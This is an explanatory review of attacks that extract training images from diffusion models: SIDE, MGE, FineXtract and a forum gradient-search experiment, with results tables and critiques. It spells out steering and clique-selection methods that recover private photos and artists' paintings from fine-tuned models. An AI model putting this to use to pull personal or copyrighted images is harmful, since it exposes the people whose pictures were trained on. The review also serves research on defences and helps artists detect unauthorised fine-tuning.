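Developers introduced classifier guidance to make a diffusion model produce a chosen kind of picture, such as a dog. It needs a second network, a classifier, which estimates the probability p(c | xₜ) that a noisy picture xₜ belongs to class c. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(xₜ | c) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the picture increases a quantity fastest. The diffusion model already provides the first term on the right, because its noise prediction is approximately −√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(xₜ). The sampler only has to add a correction from the classifier:

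ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t) − s · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

With a guidance strength s of 1, this follows Bayes' rule. A larger s favours pictures that the classifier labels with high confidence, which reduces variety and eventually lowers picture quality. Stable Diffusion instead uses classifier-free guidance.

An attacker can use the same formula with a condition that training images meet more often than other images. The ideal condition would be "belongs to the training set", but its exact probability is unknown, so each attack uses a substitute.

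### Labels made from the model's own pictures

*SIDE* (Surrogate Conditional Data Extraction; Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly targets models that take no prompts. These models copy less than models with prompts, and the attacker has no captions to try. SIDE creates labels to use in place of prompts.

The attacker first generates a batch of pictures and turns each into a vector with a ready-made network, by default SSCD. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 100 groups. The attacker discards loose groups, those whose members have an average cosine similarity to the group's centre below 0.5, and then labels each picture with the number of the nearest remaining group.

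For a small model, the attacker adds various amounts of noise to these pictures and trains a classifier to predict their labels. During the attack, the program picks a group at random for each new picture and uses classifier guidance to steer the picture towards that group. Training such a classifier for Stable Diffusion would take too much computation, so the attacker instead fine-tunes the model with LoRA on the generated pictures and their labels, which then work like prompts.

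The idea is plausible because copies of a picture that the model often reproduces will form a tight group. Carlini and colleagues looked for such groups at the end of their attack, whereas SIDE uses them as targets for further sampling. But if a memorised picture doesn't appear in the first batch, it has no group of its own, so guidance is unlikely to help find it.

None of these steps requires training data. LoRA fine-tunes the target model only on pictures that the model itself generated, so any training image that appears afterwards must have come from the original model. Chen, Wang and colleagues assume white-box access. The version for small models could work with less access, because the attacker only has to read and adjust the noise prediction at each step.

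### What the theorem proves

The theory offered for SIDE says that labels increase memorisation. To measure memorisation, the researchers place a narrow bell curve of width ε on each training image and average the curves into a distribution q. They then compare q with the distribution p of the model's output:

M(D; p, ε) = KL(q ‖ p)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A small M therefore counts as strong memorisation of the dataset D. Now let p be the distribution of all the pictures and pᵢ the distribution of those with label i. As the number of images grows and ε shrinks,

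M(Dᵢ; pᵢ, ε) − M(Dᵢ; p, ε) → −KL(pᵢ ‖ p) ≤ 0

If the labels divide the pictures into 100 equally large groups with no overlap, the difference is −log 100, or about −4.6.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove this in the appendix to their preprint for models that have learned both distributions perfectly from unlimited data. Such models can reproduce the distributions without copying individual pictures. The inequality would also hold if Dᵢ contained pictures of the same kind that the model had never seen, so M does not distinguish copying from ordinary learning.

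The theorem also doesn't explain why random labels increase copying, although the researchers present it as covering them. With unlimited data, a randomly labelled group has the same distribution as the whole set, so the difference is zero. The theorem does show that a label concentrates sampling on one kind of picture, which helps an attacker if the group contains copies.

### How many copies SIDE produces

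Chen, Wang and colleagues compared SIDE with unguided sampling and with guidance from an ordinary classifier that was not trained on noisy images. The table gives the share of generated images in their strictest similarity band, defined as an SSCD score of at least 0.6 for every dataset except CIFAR-10.

| Training set | Pictures generated | Unguided | Ordinary classifier | SIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
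| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.51% | 1.62% | 2.61% |
| CelebA-HQ-FI (faces) | 51,200 | 0.044% | 0.090% | 0.141% |
| CelebA, 25,000 images | 50,000 | 0% | 0.010% | 0.030% |
| CelebA, full | 5,120 | 0% | 0% | 0.023% |
| ImageNet | 2,560 | 0% | 0% | 0.039% |
| LAION-5B (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 512,000 | 0% | 0.096% | 0.131% |

SIDE scores highest in every row of the table, but the results for full CelebA and ImageNet are tiny, corresponding to one picture each. The researchers highlight a bigger gap on the 25,000 CelebA images, where 20.5% of SIDE's pictures had a match, compared with 8.7% with the ordinary classifier. Those matches scored only 0.4 to 0.5, below the usual cut-off for a copy, and two photographs of similar faces may well score that high.

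On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SIDE produced about 670 close matches, but they covered only about 30 different training images. The ordinary classifier produced about 490 close matches, covering 15 different images. The researchers counted matches by comparing the output with images from *MemBench* that others had already found to be memorised, so the test couldn't show whether SIDE had recovered anything new.

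The researchers trained the small models themselves, for about 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10 and 1,000 to 3,000 passes through the face datasets. Training this long on small datasets encourages copying, so the rates may be lower for models trained for ordinary use.

An attacker also has to trade the number of copies against their variety. On Stable Diffusion, using more than 400 groups increased the number of different images copied but slightly reduced the share of pictures that were copies. Stronger guidance helped only up to a point, after which the pictures scored well with the classifier but no longer resembled the training data. The attacker can't find that point without the training images or another way to recognise copies.

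In the preprint, Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried a black-box version on a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model. A genetic algorithm starts with 50 prompts, scores the resulting pictures with the classifier, and recombines and alters the best prompts. After 40,000 queries, 0.42% of the pictures they evaluated were close matches, and the rate for different training images was 0.010%. The number of images this represents is unclear, because the reported rate after the first 500 queries, 0.001%, would be a two-hundredth of an image.

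### Steering by a membership score

*MGE* replaces the clusters with a direct estimate of whether a picture was in the training set. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, take this estimate from an existing membership-inference method, the Proximal Initialization Attack. It calculates a reconstruction error for a clean picture x₀:

R(x₀) = ‖ε_θ(x₀, 0) − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(x₀, 0), t)‖

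The network first predicts the noise in the clean picture. The method mixes that noise into the picture at the strength of step t, and the network predicts the noise again. The two predictions tend to be closer together if the network was trained on the picture. The method classifies the picture as a training image if R is below a threshold τ.

Guidance needs a gradient, and a yes-or-no answer has no useful one. Mei and colleagues therefore replace the answer with a smooth curve, the sigmoid:

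p(x₀ in training set) = 1 / (1 + exp((R(x₀) − τ) / φ))

The smaller φ is, the more sharply the curve switches between 0 and 1. Because sampling works on noisy pictures, the program applies the score to the one-step guess x̂₀ at the clean picture. The gradient that goes into the guidance formula is

∇ log p = −((1 − p) / φ) · ∇R

While a picture looks unlike a training image, p is close to 0 and guidance pushes the reconstruction error R down. Only s/φ matters at this stage, so φ also controls the strength of guidance. The push fades once R falls below τ. The results on CIFAR-10 fit this, as the attack found 11 images with s = 70 and 1/φ = 2 (s/φ = 140) and 14 with s = 10 and 1/φ = 15 (s/φ = 150). The researchers attribute the benefit of a small φ to more confident membership predictions, but stronger guidance could explain much of it.

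Reducing the error can also produce adversarial examples, pictures that get a good score without resembling any training image. To prevent this, the program applies four random changes to the guessed picture: it shifts the colours, resizes it, moves it sideways and blanks out a patch. It then averages the four gradients. Memorised pictures should still score well after these changes, unlike adversarial examples. Without this augmentation, the attack found 18 images on CIFAR-10 instead of 141.

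Guidance makes each step slower, so Mei and colleagues apply it at only 12 of the 100 denoising steps, in the middle of the process. To save more computation, their program branches halfway through, making four copies of the unfinished picture and completing each with different random noise. Four finished pictures then take 250 steps instead of 400, not counting the extra computation for guidance.

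### What membership guidance adds

Mei and colleagues generated 131,072 pictures from each of several small models and compared MGE with two unguided samplers, a slow one that adds random noise at every step and a faster one that adds none. On the small models, a picture had to pass the relative-distance test from the 2023 extraction study to count as a reconstructed training image, and a person then checked the match.

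| Target | Pictures generated | MGE | Slow random sampler | Fast sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 131,072 | 141 | 55 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 131,072 | 358 | 129 | 52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 131,072 | 163 | 41 | 24 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 250,000 | 27 | 7 | 5 |

The last three columns give the number of distinct training images found. On CIFAR-10, the reported speeds imply that MGE took about three hours, the slow sampler about eleven and a half, and the fast sampler just over one. In three hours, the fast sampler would probably have found fewer than 70 images, since new ones become rarer as sampling continues. MGE therefore still finds roughly twice as many images in the same time.

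A closer control, which used MGE's own sampler and branching without guidance, found only 6 images, so guidance accounts for most of the images MGE finds. But this comparison overstates the gain for an attacker, who could use one of the better unguided samplers instead.

The attack is also sensitive to its settings. At s = 70 it found 141 images on CIFAR-10, but at s = 60 it found 70 and at s = 80 only 58. With two branches instead of four it found 60, and with eight it found 65. At these neighbouring settings, MGE found hardly more images than the slow sampler, though it was still faster.

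The peak is probably not due to luck. A version with the same main settings but a different way of estimating the gradient found 118 images, and three runs on CIFAR-100 with different seeds found between 346 and 358. But finding the best settings requires counting successes, which an attacker can't do without the training images. The same settings worked for the models trained on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so an attacker might be able to tune the attack on a public dataset first, though models with a different design needed a different guidance strength.

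In one ablation, Mei and colleagues replaced the one-step estimate of the clean image with more careful estimates that take several denoising steps. These found only 15 to 18 different images but produced nearly 13,900 repeats, so copies made up more than 10% of the output. With the one-step estimate, copies made up under 1% of the output but covered 141 different images. The careful estimates seem to have steered many samples to the same few images. The one-step estimate is better for recovering as much of the training set as possible, despite its lower share of copies.

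More accurate membership inference went with more extracted images. The most accurate method found 141 images and the other two found 33 and 70, although three methods are too few to establish how strong the link is. Mei and colleagues also ran SIDE on the same CIFAR-10 model and found 96 images, at about a quarter of MGE's speed.

SIDE's own paper reports a much higher rate on CIFAR-10, equivalent to 76 different images from 10,000 pictures. The two papers used different models and different rules for counting matches. MGE's rule requires a relative distance below 0.9, while SIDE's strictest band runs from 1.35 to 1.4. If both papers use the same scale, many of SIDE's matches would fail MGE's test.

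The version with the different gradient estimate changes the input slightly in random directions and observes how the score changes, instead of using backpropagation, the usual way to calculate gradients through a network. The attacker then doesn't need to compute with the model's weights directly, but still has to see the network's noise predictions for chosen inputs, which an ordinary image service doesn't provide.

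### Captions, threshold and timing

MGE's reconstruction error, augmentation and branching use only the target model, but the Stable Diffusion test also used training captions. Mei and colleagues took the captions of the 500 most duplicated images in LAION-2B and generated 500 pictures from each. To count successes, they used the detection method of Carlini and colleagues and also compared every output with the 500 original images. The result of 27 against 7 shows that guidance can recover more from captions an attacker already has, but not that MGE can find memorised images in Stable Diffusion without access to the training set.

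The paper gives the threshold as τ = 12.5 in a comparison of membership classifiers but does not explain how the researchers chose it. The usual way to choose a threshold would be to calculate the error for known training images and for other images, then pick a value that separates the two groups. That requires some training data. An approximate value may be enough for guidance, because τ hardly affects the gradient when the error is much larger.

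The reported speed on Stable Diffusion is hard to believe. At 0.075 finds per minute, 27 finds take six hours, so a single A800, a data-centre graphics card, would have generated 250,000 guided pictures in that time, or nearly 12 per second. Wu and colleagues, whose attack comes next, needed 3.4 seconds per picture on a similar card, a rate at which 250,000 pictures would take almost ten days. MGE's 25 denoising steps and its branching could shorten this, but hardly to six hours. The reported speed for the ablation without branching is also inconsistent, at 0.032 finds per minute in the text and 0.003 in the table. The image counts may still be right, but how much computation the attack needs on Stable Diffusion remains uncertain.

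### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Many people fine-tune Stable Diffusion on a handful of pictures, such as photographs of a pet or paintings by one artist, and share the result on sites like Civitai and Hugging Face. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2024) presents FineXtract, an attack that tries to recover those pictures. The attacker downloads both the fine-tuned model and its base model, and uses the difference between them to guide sampling.

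Let p be the distribution of the base model's output, p′ that of the fine-tuned model, and q that of the fine-tuning images. Wu and colleagues assume that fine-tuning moves the model part of the way from p to q:

p′(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 − λ) · q(x)^λ

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with longer training. Taking logarithms and gradients, then solving for q, gives a noise prediction that should lead to the fine-tuning images:

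ε_q = ε′ + (w − 1)(ε′ − ε), with w = 1/λ

Here ε is the base model's prediction and ε′ is the fine-tuned model's. The formula moves the prediction further in the direction that fine-tuning changed it. If the base model predicts 0.2 for one value and the fine-tuned model predicts 0.3, then w = 3 gives 0.5. No separate classifier is needed, because the difference between the models indicates which pictures fine-tuning made more likely.

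If the attacker knows the caption c used in fine-tuning, the formula becomes

ε_q(c) ≈ ε′(c) + (w′ − 1)(ε′(c) − ε) + k · ε

where ε is the base model's prediction without a prompt and w′ sets the guidance strength. According to the derivation, k should not be negative, but k = −0.02 worked best in practice. The assumption about fine-tuning is therefore useful for building the attack but is not an exact description of what happens.

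The attacker generates 50 pictures for every picture in the fine-tuning set and links those whose SSCD similarity is above a threshold. The attacker raises the threshold until the number of cliques equals the number of fine-tuning images, then keeps the most central picture of each clique. This requires knowing or guessing how many fine-tuning images there were.

### How much of a fine-tuning set comes back

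Wu and colleagues tested the attack on models fine-tuned with 4 to 6 photographs of an object or 10 paintings by an artist. They fine-tuned the models using either DreamBooth, which changes most of the model's weights, or LoRA. They also attacked ten models that other people had shared on Hugging Face along with the training images. The baseline was ordinary classifier-free guidance followed by the same clustering.

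| Fine-tuning | Baseline, SSCD above 0.7 | FineXtract, above 0.7 | Baseline, above 0.6 | FineXtract, above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, objects | 15% | 25% | 36% | 45% |
| DreamBooth, paintings | 3% | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| LoRA, objects | 1% | 4% | 5% | 18% |
| LoRA, paintings | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| DreamBooth, shared models | 4% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| LoRA, shared models | 0% | 2% | 4% | 11% |

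According to the paper's abstract, FineXtract recovers about 20% of the images in most cases. That fits the results under the looser cut-off of 0.6 better than those under the strict one, where only one of the six tests reached 20%. These shares are still large compared with those from attacks on full-scale models, where researchers recover a few dozen or a hundred images out of hundreds of millions. A model that trains repeatedly on five photographs has far more opportunity to memorise each one.

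The attack also takes little compute. For five fine-tuning images, it generates 250 pictures, which takes about 14 minutes at 3.4 seconds each. Loading two models at once raised the memory requirement from about 12 to 16 gigabytes.

FineXtract uses no fine-tuning images, but its main results assume the attacker knows the caption. On models fine-tuned on the work of four artists, the attack recovered 35% of the paintings at the 0.6 cut-off with the full caption and none with an empty prompt. Captions in this kind of fine-tuning are often short and easy to guess, such as "a dog".

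The attacker may also recover part of the caption from the weights. Fine-tuning changes the layers that read the text vectors, and those changes tend to point towards the caption's vectors. Wu and colleagues search for words whose vectors produce a large response to the change. For example, they recovered "henri paintings matisse" from "art style of Fauvism henri matisse" in about two minutes. Captions recovered this way gave a success rate of 15%. Longer captions were harder to recover.

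The researchers chose shared models with published training sets because counting successes requires the original images. One important use of the attack is for artists who suspect that someone fine-tuned a model on their paintings. They already have the originals and can compare the output with them. A close match would be strong evidence, provided that the base model could not already produce the painting.

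Wu and colleagues tested two defences that alter the images during fine-tuning. Cutout removes a square from each picture, and RandAugment applies random changes, such as much higher contrast. On the four artists, Cutout reduced the success rate from 35% to 8%, and RandAugment reduced it to 3%. The alterations also appeared in the generated pictures, most of which the researchers consider unusable. An automatic quality score fell less sharply, from 0.525 to 0.487 with Cutout and 0.479 with RandAugment. An attacker with an open model can switch off defences that act only during sampling.

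### A one-day gradient search

A forum post describes a one-day attempt to find memorised images using a graphics card that costs about 20 cents an hour to rent. The attempt builds on the observation that some neurons respond unusually strongly to prompts that trigger copies. The program measures how many standard deviations each neuron's activity is from its usual level. It then changes the encoded prompt step by step to increase the variance of these values, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

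The search produced meaningless pictures when it started from "A man smiling". A penalty for moving too far from the original prompt made them look more realistic but did not lead to a memorised image. The search worked much better from "I Am Chris Farley", the beginning of a longer headline already known to trigger a copy. The shorter prompt alone did not reproduce the memorised image, but after the search the model generated it with more than one seed.

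The author very roughly estimates a 30- to 40-fold gain over random search. This estimate assumes that the method works half the time, although the author tested essentially one example in depth and the results depended on the settings. The search needs no training images, only ordinary inputs to measure each neuron's usual activity. However, the successful starting phrase came from a list of known memorised prompts. The experiment therefore suggests that an attacker who knows part of a caption could recover the rest of its effect, but the author found no memorised image whose prompt was not already on the list.
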